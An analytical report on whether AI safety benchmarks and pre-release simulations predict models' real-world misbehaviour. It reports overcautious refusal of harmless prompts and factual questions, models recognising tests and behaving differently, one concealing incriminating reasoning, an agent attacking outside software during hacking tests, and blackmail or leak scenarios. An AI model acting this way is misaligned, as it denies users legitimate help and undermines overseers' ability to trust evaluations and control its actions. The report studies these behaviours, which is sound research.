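The study found a correlation of r = 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of one kind of misbehaviour and one release. This is weak evidence about models, because the kinds of misbehaviour differ so much in frequency. GPT-5.4 invented facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, so a forecaster who knew only that invented facts are common and extremist content is rare would get a high correlation.

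Across the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 correlate with the model's published actual rates at about 0.88. GPT-5.2's old rates, which contain no information about GPT-5.4, correlate with them at about 0.87, so the simulation's use of the new model adds little to the correlation.

Comparing predicted and actual changes from GPT-5.2 is more informative, because it removes the differences in how common each kind of misbehaviour is. For each kind, the predicted change is the forecast divided by GPT-5.2's rate, and the actual change is GPT-5.4's rate divided by GPT-5.2's rate. The logarithms of these two ratios have a correlation of about 0.39, which rises to about 0.73 if calculator hacking, which the forecast missed badly, is excluded. Both correlations are slightly inflated because a chance error in GPT-5.2's measured rate shifts the two ratios in the same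 direction.

So the simulation seems to pick up something about the new model, but far less than the correlation of 0.91 suggests. Comparing benchmark scores with outcomes across many kinds of risk at once has the same problem. A high correlation may only mean that some failures are common in every model, but a buyer wants to know which model fails more often.

### The same method with public conversations

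Other developers, regulators and researchers don't have access to OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, the public collection that Yu and colleagues used to estimate how often people make harmful requests. Its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers got free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 old public conversations from WildChat. They then used the rates of misbehaviour in these replies to predict which of two models would misbehave less in ChatGPT, taking one kind of misbehaviour at a time. The predictions were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance (p = 0.0025), but a buyer who relied on them to choose between two models would pick the worse one more than a third of the time. This accuracy corresponds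 to an AUC of about 0.64, close to the 0.62 reported earlier for separating Mistral's models from Anthropic's using single responses.

Forecasts of rates from WildChat were also less accurate. They were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. More than half of the 27 changes from one model to the next in the first table were smaller than 1.5-fold. WildChat can be used to detect changes this small only if its errors are about the same for both models and cancel out.

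In a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) added OpenAI's o3 and the original GPT-5, for a total of five models. For each kind of misbehaviour, they ranked the models by their WildChat rates and by their actual rates, then compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.57 over 18 kinds of misbehaviour (p = 0.00002). For comparison, a forecast that swapped the best and third-best of five models but placed the other three correctly would score 0.6 and put seven of the ten pairs in the right order.

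This is a fairer measure than r = 0.91 because it compares models within each kind of misbehaviour. But the very small p-value comes from treating the 18 kinds of misbehaviour as the sample, and every ranking contains the same five models, all from one developer.

The two publications give different error figures for the same method because they cover different models. The next table shows the average factor by which WildChat forecasts were wrong for the types of misbehaviour classed as misalignment, which are mostly forms of dishonesty. Outside testers usually can't see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it replies, so the grader in both studies couldn't see it either.

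| | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 (Williams and colleagues) | The same three, o3 and GPT-5 (Sheahan and Carroll) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader sees the reasoning | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Grader doesn't see it | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Hiding the reasoning increased the error less than one might expect, given that some of these categories depend on whether the model knew that what it said was false. The increase varied by category, and Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a fact.

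WildChat does worst at predicting how agents behave. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour that depend most on tools and longer tasks, such as lying about what a tool returned or falsely claiming to have finished the work, as for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the average error is only 3.6 across eight kinds that include all six, so they must have averaged the two figures differently. WildChat's poor result here is unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

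Sheahan and Carroll also ran WildChat prompts on 15 models from four laboratories. They had no record of how models from companies other than OpenAI behave in use, so only the comparisons among OpenAI's models test whether results before release predict behaviour after release.

### Recognising a test

A test might fail to predict a model's behaviour because the model can detect that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, using GPT-5.2 on real conversations, simulated conversations and traditional tests. The traditional tests included scheming (pursuing hidden aims), reward hacking, programming and mathematics.

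The researchers first gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. They also used a monitor to count how often GPT-5.2's chain of thought mentioned that someone was testing the model's alignment. A second monitor counted "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how graders or overseers will judge the work.

| | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
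|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The detector had an easy job, since its reasoning suggests that it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. A model that behaved well only when this detector would classify the conversation as a test would look almost perfect in testing but behave well in about one in 20 real conversations.

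A model that can recognise a test when asked directly, as the detector was, may not do so unprompted. GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test while working on the programming and mathematics tests, as expected, since these weren't alignment tests. Even among the scheming tests, the top figure of 26.8% comes mostly from one large test, in which the model had a chance to sabotage safety research. It mentioned being tested in 44% of those runs, but never did so in eight of the other 14 scheming tests.

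A model's internal activations may also differ between tests and ordinary use, even when its written output doesn't mention the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read these activations, could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the information is present in the models, but not that they use it.

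### Behaving differently because of it

To find out whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness while keeping the test the same. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises two such experiments from 2025. Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal activations to make the models more or less aware of being tested. Safety-relevant behaviour changed by different amounts in different models, and not always in the same direction. Schoen and colleagues inserted or deleted remarks about testing in a model's chain of thought, which changed how often the model acted covertly.

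The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Aranguri and Bloom, cited in the same paper, found that models often behave more safely when they mention a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) also reports that studies have linked such remarks to more refusals and inflated safety scores. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that the remarks have little effect on behaviour, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently.

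These results may be compatible. The scenarios that look most like tests may also be those where the right conduct is most obvious. Models would then mention the test and behave well in the same runs, even if recognising the test did not cause the good behaviour. Only experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested can rule this out, and in those run so far, the effect seems to differ between models.

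Differences in how often models recognise tests can change which models are flagged. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of real tasks. One recognises half of the test scenarios as tests and behaves perfectly in those, so it misbehaves in 5% of all test scenarios. The other recognises none and misbehaves in 10%. A threshold of 7% would flag only the second model, although both are equally risky. If awareness lowered every model's score by the same proportion, the scores would still rank the models correctly.

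OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how hard it has become to interpret a low rate of misbehaviour in tests. In a simulated research task run by the testing organisation Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra also mentioned being tested in 41% of samples across Apollo's tests, and in 51% when it reasoned for as long as it was allowed. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

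Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment, and the model attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that no real system is at risk, the 12% rate overstates how often it would attack real systems. The Institute doesn't yet know whether this is the explanation. It notes that in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated and then did things they weren't allowed to do.

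### Agents and later releases

The simulation avoids most of these problems for chat, since its prompts are real. Agents are harder to simulate because they read files, run commands and send requests over a network. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model make up the tools' responses instead. They gave this tool simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only network access. A judge comparing simulated and real runs then mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

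OpenAI used this method on Astra before its release, with 54,218 programming tasks from its own employees. Astra took 34 actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The simulation matched real use less closely here than in the original work. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% for a mixture of earlier models in the original work. To check whether this awareness explained the improvement, OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown it. Astra still took 57% fewer of the objectionable actions than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks.

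That check is useful but incomplete, because it removes only the cases where a model wrote down what it suspected. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there.

OpenAI has made forecasts for other models too, but has published no check of them against later use. It had changed the simulation so much by the time of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with that model's behaviour after release. The card forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 on average, with 40% more sexual content and about 40% fewer harmful replies on mental health. OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, and the resulting rates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real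 ones. This is good evidence that the simulation now reproduces real conditions more closely, but it can't show how accurate the forecasts are when the model is new and people's requests change.

### What the forecasts leave out

In all these comparisons, the same grader produced the forecast and judged the real conversations used to check it. If the grader missed half of all invented facts both before and after release, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly while the true rate was twice as high. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated for its system cards, but they acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. The comparisons also count bad replies and don't measure whether anyone came to harm.

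The conversations come from a filtered part of ChatGPT's traffic that excludes Enterprise customers, API use, temporary chats, chats with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who intend serious harm may well prefer some of those routes. The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol covered only disallowed content in chats, so it did not cover the attack on Hugging Face that the model helped carry out during a hacking test.

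The evidence is also weak for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues know of one that appeared in ChatGPT during the study period: calculator hacking, which arrived with GPT-5.1. They show that an audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release. The audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new. From a sample of about 700,000, they infer that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, provided that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. Calculator hacking is weak support for that assumption, because it is a single case, was fairly common and was found in retrospect.

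Catastrophic failures could be so rare that a simulation of a million conversations could easily miss them. A new model's abilities may also lead people to use it in new ways, which a replay of old conversations cannot include.

All the checks against real use come from OpenAI and concern its own models. WildChat consists of conversations with old ChatGPT models, so it may work better for OpenAI's newer models than for other developers' models. Williams and colleagues urge other laboratories to test public data against their own traffic. None appears to have published such a test, so a buyer comparing an OpenAI model with one from Anthropic, Google or xAI has a forecast checked against real use for, at most, the OpenAI model.

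## Does a safety score mean the same thing at every developer?

Two developers' models can get the same score on a single safety benchmark but differ in which requests they refuse, so comparing them by score can mislead a buyer. HarmBench, in the version that Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard uses, has about 300 requests for help with hacking, harassment and other harms, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. One model could refuse all the harmful requests but only 20 of the copyright requests. Another could refuse all the copyright requests but comply with 80 of the harmful ones. Both would score about 80%, but a buyer worried about hacking would have good reason to prefer the first.

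Scores also depend on safeguards, settings and graders. If these affect one developer's models more than another's, models with equal scores can behave differently, even when every item measures the same thing for both.

### One tendency or several?

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and traits with tests, has dealt with this problem for decades. Item response theory, one of its main tools, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together. A common version gives the probability that a model passes an item as

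P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates models just above that difficulty from models just below it. On a safety test, "ability" can simply mean a tendency to refuse. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. With a = 1, a model that is one unit more able passes 73% of the time, and with a = 3 it passes 95% of the time.

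The formula assumes that models differ along one dimension. Other versions give each model several abilities, one for each kind of item. If a single tendency determines the results, the extra abilities shouldn't help predict responses the researchers left out when fitting the formula.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tried this on HELM Safety, which averages five benchmarks into one score. Four of the five could plausibly measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of those, models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, they passed 67%. The analysis covers 81 models and 398 items. Two language models graded each response, which counted as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

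Stewart and colleagues fitted each version to 80% of the responses and used it to predict the rest. The three-dimensional version gives each model separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and copyright requests. The seven-dimensional version divides the items by subject. In the table, lower log-loss is better, and the last column converts it into the typical (geometric mean) probability the forecasts gave to the actual outcomes. The first row is calculated from the overall pass rate.

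| Forecast | Log-loss | Probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| 67% for every response | 0.63 | 53% |
| One dimension, best version | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three dimensions | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions | 0.255 | 77% |

HarmBench seems to measure more than one tendency, because a statistical model with three abilities did better than one with a single ability in all five random splits of the data. But a single ability, combined with the difficulty of each item, still achieves about five sixths of the improvement that three abilities do, so the HarmBench score can be good enough for rough sorting even if it mixes several tendencies.

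The advantage of three dimensions may also be smaller than it appears in the table, because one of the one-dimensional fits appears to have failed. The two-parameter formula above had a log-loss of 0.470, while a simpler version with the same value of a for every item had 0.330. The simpler version is a special case of the two-parameter formula, so it shouldn't fit the training responses better if the software finds the best fit, but the published statistics imply that it did. The 0.322 in the table comes from a third version, which gives even the weakest model some minimum chance of passing each item. A better fit of the two-parameter formula might have narrowed the gap between one and three dimensions.

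Copyright requests stand out most. Models' abilities on direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, but their ability on copyright requests correlates with those two at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it has memorised the text, and much less on whether it judges the request to be harmful. Without the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. A buyer worried about dangerous requests would probably lose little by combining direct and contextual requests, but should leave copyright out.

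### Matching models from different developers

An item shows differential item functioning if models of equal estimated ability pass it at different rates depending on their group. A difference between the groups' averages isn't enough. If Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at refusing every kind of request, no item would show differential item functioning, because models of equal estimated ability would still pass each item at the same rate.

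Stewart and colleagues sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by estimated ability, then compared the two groups' odds of passing each item within each band. If 8 of 10 OpenAI models in a band passed an item and 2 of 5 Anthropic models did, the odds would be 4 and 0.67, for an odds ratio of 6. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the three bands into one odds ratio per item. To see how extreme a ratio chance could produce, the researchers simulated 5,000 sets of responses in which the developer made no difference. They set the cutoff so that no item exceeded it in 95% of the simulated sets.

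When Stewart and colleagues gave each model a single ability score, 13 of the 398 items exceeded the cutoff. Only one item did when they scored direct, contextual and copyright requests separately. Two did when they scored the seven subjects separately, and both were about cybercrime.

One explanation for the fall is that the single score matched the wrong models. If OpenAI's models are better at refusing copyright requests and Anthropic's are better at refusing the rest, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same total would differ on both kinds of item. Matching models on a separate score for each kind would remove these differences.

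Stewart and colleagues say the fall is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. The separate scores come from the same items that the researchers are testing. If OpenAI had trained its models specifically to refuse copyright requests, their copyright scores would rise, and matching models on those scores would hide a real difference between the developers. The fall from 13 to 1 is therefore not evidence that the developers' models behave alike.

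The fall also looks less dramatic with a looser cutoff. If each item is tested separately at the usual 5% level, about 20 of the 398 should be flagged by chance. The single score produced 94 flags, and the three separate scores still produced 50. Some of the excess could arise because models from the same developer resemble each other, which the simulations don't account for.

The 13 flagged items have little effect on the total score. Even if all of them favoured the same developer by 50 percentage points, the total would change by only 1.6 points. That would matter here because the average pass rates are close, at 88.9% for Anthropic's models and 86.6% for OpenAI's. The gap between closed and open-weight models is much wider, at 77.6% against 50.7%, and no item in that comparison exceeded the strict cutoff.

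### Three rankings of the same 18 models

Benchmarks for agents differ more than HarmBench's items do. Wang and colleagues, whose audit also found the weakness in R-Judge's F1 score, compared three of these benchmarks. In R-Judge, models judge records of agents' conduct, while the other two benchmarks test a model's own conduct. InjecAgent tests resistance to indirect prompt injection through tool output, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Eighteen models from 2024 and 2025 have usable scores on all three. The ranks below are calculated from those scores, with 1 as the safest. For R-Judge, they use specificity, which rewards models for avoiding false alarms.

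| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17 | 15 | 3 |
| Mistral Nemo | 5 | 16 | 15 |

The model ranked safest is o3-mini, GPT-4.1 nano or Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the benchmark. Too few test items can't explain the disagreement, because each ranking barely changed when Wang and colleagues resampled its items. The benchmarks measure different behaviours, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong, but a developer can't substitute one for another.

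Agreement between the benchmarks is weak. Wang and colleagues report a median correlation of 0.22, but the figures they publish for the three pairs are mostly lower: +0.30 for R-Judge and InjecAgent, +0.02 for R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 for InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The median presumably includes other pairs or ignores the signs.

Across the 18 models in the audit, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm scores was +0.02. An early version with only seven models gave −0.64, which suggested that models that did well on R-Judge did badly on AgentHarm. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what two unrelated rankings would produce. The figure for 18 models isn't stable either. It ranges from −0.22 to +0.39 when one developer at a time is left out.

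Wang and colleagues also checked the scores against three outside criteria. The first is success at customer-service tasks, a non-safety outcome that shows whether a supposed safety score really measures competence. The second is how often a model avoids blackmailing someone or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The third is how well it resists jailbreaks on StrongREJECT, a separate test.

The researchers calculated partial correlations to remove the influence of general capability, which they measured with a composite of two knowledge exams. They ranked the models by safety score, by criterion and by capability, subtracted the values predicted by the capability rank from the first two ranks, and correlated the remainders. To get the 95% intervals, they resampled whole developers instead of single models.

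| Benchmark | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | −0.09 (−0.62 to 0.41) | 0.37 (−0.16 to 0.74) | −0.11 (−0.73 to 0.56) |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 (−0.28 to 0.62) | 0.28 (−0.30 to 0.57) | 0.21 (−0.36 to 0.67) |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 (−0.79 to 0.23) | 0.13 (−0.39 to 0.59) | 0.72 (0.17 to 0.97) |

Eight of the nine intervals include zero, and most also include correlations strong enough to be useful. With about 18 models, a study like this would reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.6. The table therefore can't show that R-Judge and InjecAgent predict nothing, but it gives a buyer no good reason to rely on them for these purposes.

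The exception is the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance. Both test whether a model complies with harmful requests, and the correlation is good evidence that they measure something in common. However, it excludes two models that have no usable AgentHarm score. If both had scored as very safe, the correlation would fall to 0.46 and its interval would include zero.

AgentHarm is much worse at predicting blackmail, where the model does harm that nobody asked for. In a post on tests from summer 2026, which cover models from six developers, Anthropic distinguishes harmful compliance, where the model carries out a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, where it pursues motives of its own. Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that the distinction is worth keeping, though the evidence that AgentHarm predicts the first better than the second is borderline once developers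 are resampled.

### Safety scores and capability

A safety score can rise because a model has become more capable, without any change in how willing it is to do harm. In 2024, Ren and colleagues popularised the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress in safety. They warned that many supposed safety measures might largely measure general ability.

Wang and colleagues' later results are more mixed. Balanced accuracy on R-Judge is closely related to capability, correlating at 0.71 with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This makes sense because a model has to understand a record to notice the danger in it. But specificity, calculated from the same R-Judge answers, correlates with MMLU at only 0.16. So whether R-Judge is confounded with capability depends on whether one uses balanced accuracy or specificity.

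More capable models can also behave worse. Among the original 21 models, the more capable ones were more likely to blackmail or leak, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and good behaviour. The correlation was +0.07 in 19 models added later and −0.16 across all 40. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance. But adjusting every safety score for capability in the same direction would sometimes make the scores less accurate.

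Weak models can also look safe because they fail at harmful tasks. AgentHarm scores how much of the harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. This may partly explain why Llama 3.1 8B ranks first. On InjecAgent, only 116 of its 300 outputs were valid. Its robustness was 32% among the valid outputs, but would be 12% if every invalid output counted as a successful attack and 74% if every one counted as safe. More capable models tend to produce a higher share of valid outputs, so the way invalid outputs are counted affects weak models most.

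How much it matters why a model does no harm depends on how the score will be used. A buyer who will only ever use Llama 3.1 8B may not care whether it does no harm because it is incompetent or because it was trained well. A regulator who wants to know whether Meta's methods make models safe should care a great deal, because the next model may be competent enough to do harm.

Models with similar exam results ranged from almost always blackmailing or leaking to never doing so. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that the developer accounted for about 34% of the variation in ranks on blackmail and leaks, and 57% on jailbreaks. These estimates come from seven developers with a few models each, and the exams don't measure every kind of capability. The estimates therefore don't prove that developers' practices cause the differences, but they do suggest that safety scores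 can contain information about a developer that capability scores lack.

### When two very different tests agree

Sheahan and Carroll got a much more encouraging result at OpenAI. They had 15 models from four laboratories write replies to 10,000 old conversations from WildChat, then used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They didn't give the judge a list of forbidden behaviours, because developers disagree about what to allow. They ranked the models by the share of replies flagged.

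They compared this ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial conversations designed to provoke deception, resistance to oversight and other serious misconduct. Eleven models appeared in both rankings. The rank correlation was ρ = 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order. For comparison, the rankings of developers on Bosnjakovic's 14 failings correlated at about 0.49.

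Such close agreement is surprising because the two sets of conversations have little in common. Most of the WildChat sample is short, ordinary chats. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. The first is that models may differ in some general safety trait that affects both everyday replies and conduct in high-stakes situations. If so, a cheap test on ordinary chats could warn of serious misconduct. The second is that Petri's overall score may depend mainly on ordinary failings, such as making things up, following instructions badly or refusing at the wrong time. Both tests would then measure everyday quality, and their agreement would be little evidence about sabotage or deception.

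Sheahan and Carroll don't choose between these explanations, but the second seems more likely. When a score averages many behaviours, the ones on which models differ most have the most influence on the ranking. If nearly all the models rarely resist oversight but differ widely in how often they invent facts, the ranking will mostly reflect how often they invent facts. The weak correlations between Wang and colleagues' narrower tests also count against a strong general trait, although those tests used older models. Researchers could test this by using only Petri's most serious scenarios and checking whether the WildChat ranking still predicts the results.

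Release dates could also inflate the agreement. Sheahan and Carroll report similar trends over time on both tests. If newer models generally do better on both, the rankings will agree to some extent even if the tests have nothing else in common. A fairer check would compare models released at about the same time, as buyers usually have to do. A smaller uncertainty is that the Petri results came from a published graph with some unlabeled points, and Sheahan and Carroll inferred those models' names from their release dates.

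The grading may also be biased because an OpenAI model judged OpenAI's own models. The replies didn't carry model names, but OpenAI's models share policies and training, so the judge might still have favoured replies that fit its own standards. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading with o3, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. The agreement with Petri is better evidence against strong favouritism, since Petri comes from a competitor. However, that comparison covers only 11 of the 15 models and can't rule out a small bias that affects the rates without changing the order.

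### Why refusal rates mislead

HarmBench and many similar tests give a model credit for refusing. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) argues that a safety test should instead measure whether the response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. Such a test should include some requests that are harmless in intent but risky to answer badly, such as a question about the right dose of a drug.

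In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports the company's example of conversations about suicide. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do very well on a refusal-based test, but it would leave a person in crisis without support or a referral to anyone who could help. In biology and computer security, Anthropic recommends engaging with legitimate requests while withholding operational details that would help someone do damage. A grader that only checks for refusals would count such a response as a failure.

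Anthropic also recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests. Wang and colleagues did so with XSTest, which pairs dangerous prompts with harmless ones that resemble them. All the models they tested refused between 83% and 100% of the dangerous prompts. But Claude 3 Haiku also refused 60% of the harmless prompts and o3-mini refused 30%, while every other model refused 15% or less. A company that compared developers only by refusals of dangerous prompts would not penalize these two models for refusing more harmless ones.

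The same problem affects tests of honesty. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined as many as 70% of factual questions in tests that didn't allow web searches. On a test about real people, the Claude models rarely gave false information, while OpenAI's o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers but also more false ones. On another set of short questions, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was about the same for all three models. Claude would therefore seem more honest than o3 to someone who counts only false answers, but hardly any different to someone who looks only at the questions each model chose to answer.

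### The same prompts under different conditions

OpenAI's half of that exercise shows how hard it is to test two developers' models equally, even when both companies cooperate. OpenAI compared Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards so the tests could run. OpenAI warned that it wasn't aiming for exact comparisons.

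Settings alone could change how the models ranked. In one test, the models had to act as maths tutors who guide students without revealing the answer, while users tried to talk them into revealing it. Sonnet 4 without reasoning did much better than Opus 4 with reasoning. Opus 4 also did better without reasoning in tests of scheming. A single score for "Claude" would depend on which setting the testers used.

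Identical instructions didn't make the conditions equal either. OpenAI's models accept a developer message, a separate channel for instructions from the company building a product. The Claude models had no equivalent, so OpenAI didn't use it in the comparison. When OpenAI put the tutoring rules in a developer message, GPT-4.1's score rose above 0.75 and o3's exceeded 0.98. Leaving the message out is fairer for comparing models under the same conditions, but scores that include it may be closer to what a customer using that feature would get.

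The grader also treated the developers' models differently. On a version of StrongREJECT with 60 forbidden questions and about 20 variations of each, OpenAI's reasoning models scored slightly higher than Claude. After reading many of the responses, OpenAI concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. The grader tended to misjudge indirect refusals, which the Claude models gave more often. For example, when a supposed landlord asked how to disguise discrimination against tenants, Opus 4 described lawful ways to screen applicants, and the grader marked this as a failure. The finding is more credible because OpenAI had no commercial reason to correct the result in Anthropic's favour.

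Even a small error of this kind can matter. If the grader wrongly fails a tenth of redirections, a model that redirects 30% of harmful requests will have a failure rate three percentage points too high, while a model that bluntly refuses them all will be unaffected. That difference is larger than the gap between the OpenAI and Anthropic averages on HarmBench. Checking the grader against people's judgments would fix the problem only if it were done separately for each developer's models, because an overall accuracy of 97% could hide errors that nearly all fall on one developer.

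The source of the prompts can also favour one developer. OpenAI's testers had found some of the prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models and keeping what worked. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of all possible prompts and their weaknesses are unrelated. If testers keep only the prompts on which the first model failed, it will do very badly on the resulting test, while the second will still fail on 10%. Claude's good results on some of OpenAI's tests may partly reflect this advantage. The scheming tests were also mostly developed against smaller OpenAI models, yet OpenAI saw almost no difference between the two companies' models. That might mean the models share weaknesses, or that Claude would have done worse on a neutral test.

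Models may also differ in how they react to being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about how graders would judge them respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. For those models, the tests overstated the problem. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still somewhat useful for ranking. The post doesn't show that this holds when comparing models from different developers, which might reason about graders differently.

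A safety score can also depend on whether testers measure a model with or without its safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that either result alone can mislead. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a post by FAR.AI, gives an example from 2024. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous requests about chemistry. But on a test of knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, o1 was among the best models, with 70% to 75% correct, while Gemini got only 45%. If somebody stole both models and removed their safeguards, o1 would presumably be more dangerous, despite the similar compliance rates.

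A safeguard can change which model a tester is measuring. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Fable 5 classified some science questions in independent tests as cybersecurity or biology and passed them to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through the task. The switch was recorded only in a log separate from the response. The testers therefore reported one set of results for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and another that included answers from Opus 4.8. A customer of Anthropic's service would want the results that include Opus 4.8, while a regulator asking what Fable 5 itself can do would need the results for Fable 5 alone.

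## Do capability scores predict what people can do with a model?

A regulator who knows what a model can do by itself still doesn't know what people can do with it. If a model solves the test tasks, people usually infer that someone could cause more harm with it than without it. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the difference a model makes to what someone can achieve.

Five factors affect what people can do with a model, and any of them can make a capability score a poor predictor. Elicitation means getting the model to perform as well as it can, which may take better prompts than most people write. Usability is whether the person can understand the model's answer, notice its mistakes and act on the right part of it. The person's own skill also matters, because good instructions don't replace manual dexterity. Physical or operational obstacles, such as missing equipment or a lack of time,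 can stop someone who knows exactly what to do. Defences, including the model's safeguards, a company's network security and the police, can stop a plan that would otherwise have worked.

Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems in an attack, and each of the five links holds half the time, independently of the others. The attack then succeeds in 0.8 × 0.5⁵ = 2.5% of attempts. A model that solves 90% of the problems raises this only to 2.8%. But if the new model is also easier for beginners to use, so that elicitation and usability each hold 70% of the time, the success rate rises from 2.5% to 5.5%. Testers who ran the benchmark without ordinary users would see the ten-point gain in problems solved but miss the larger effect of easier use.

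### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested several of these links together. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, so the trial did not test that defence.

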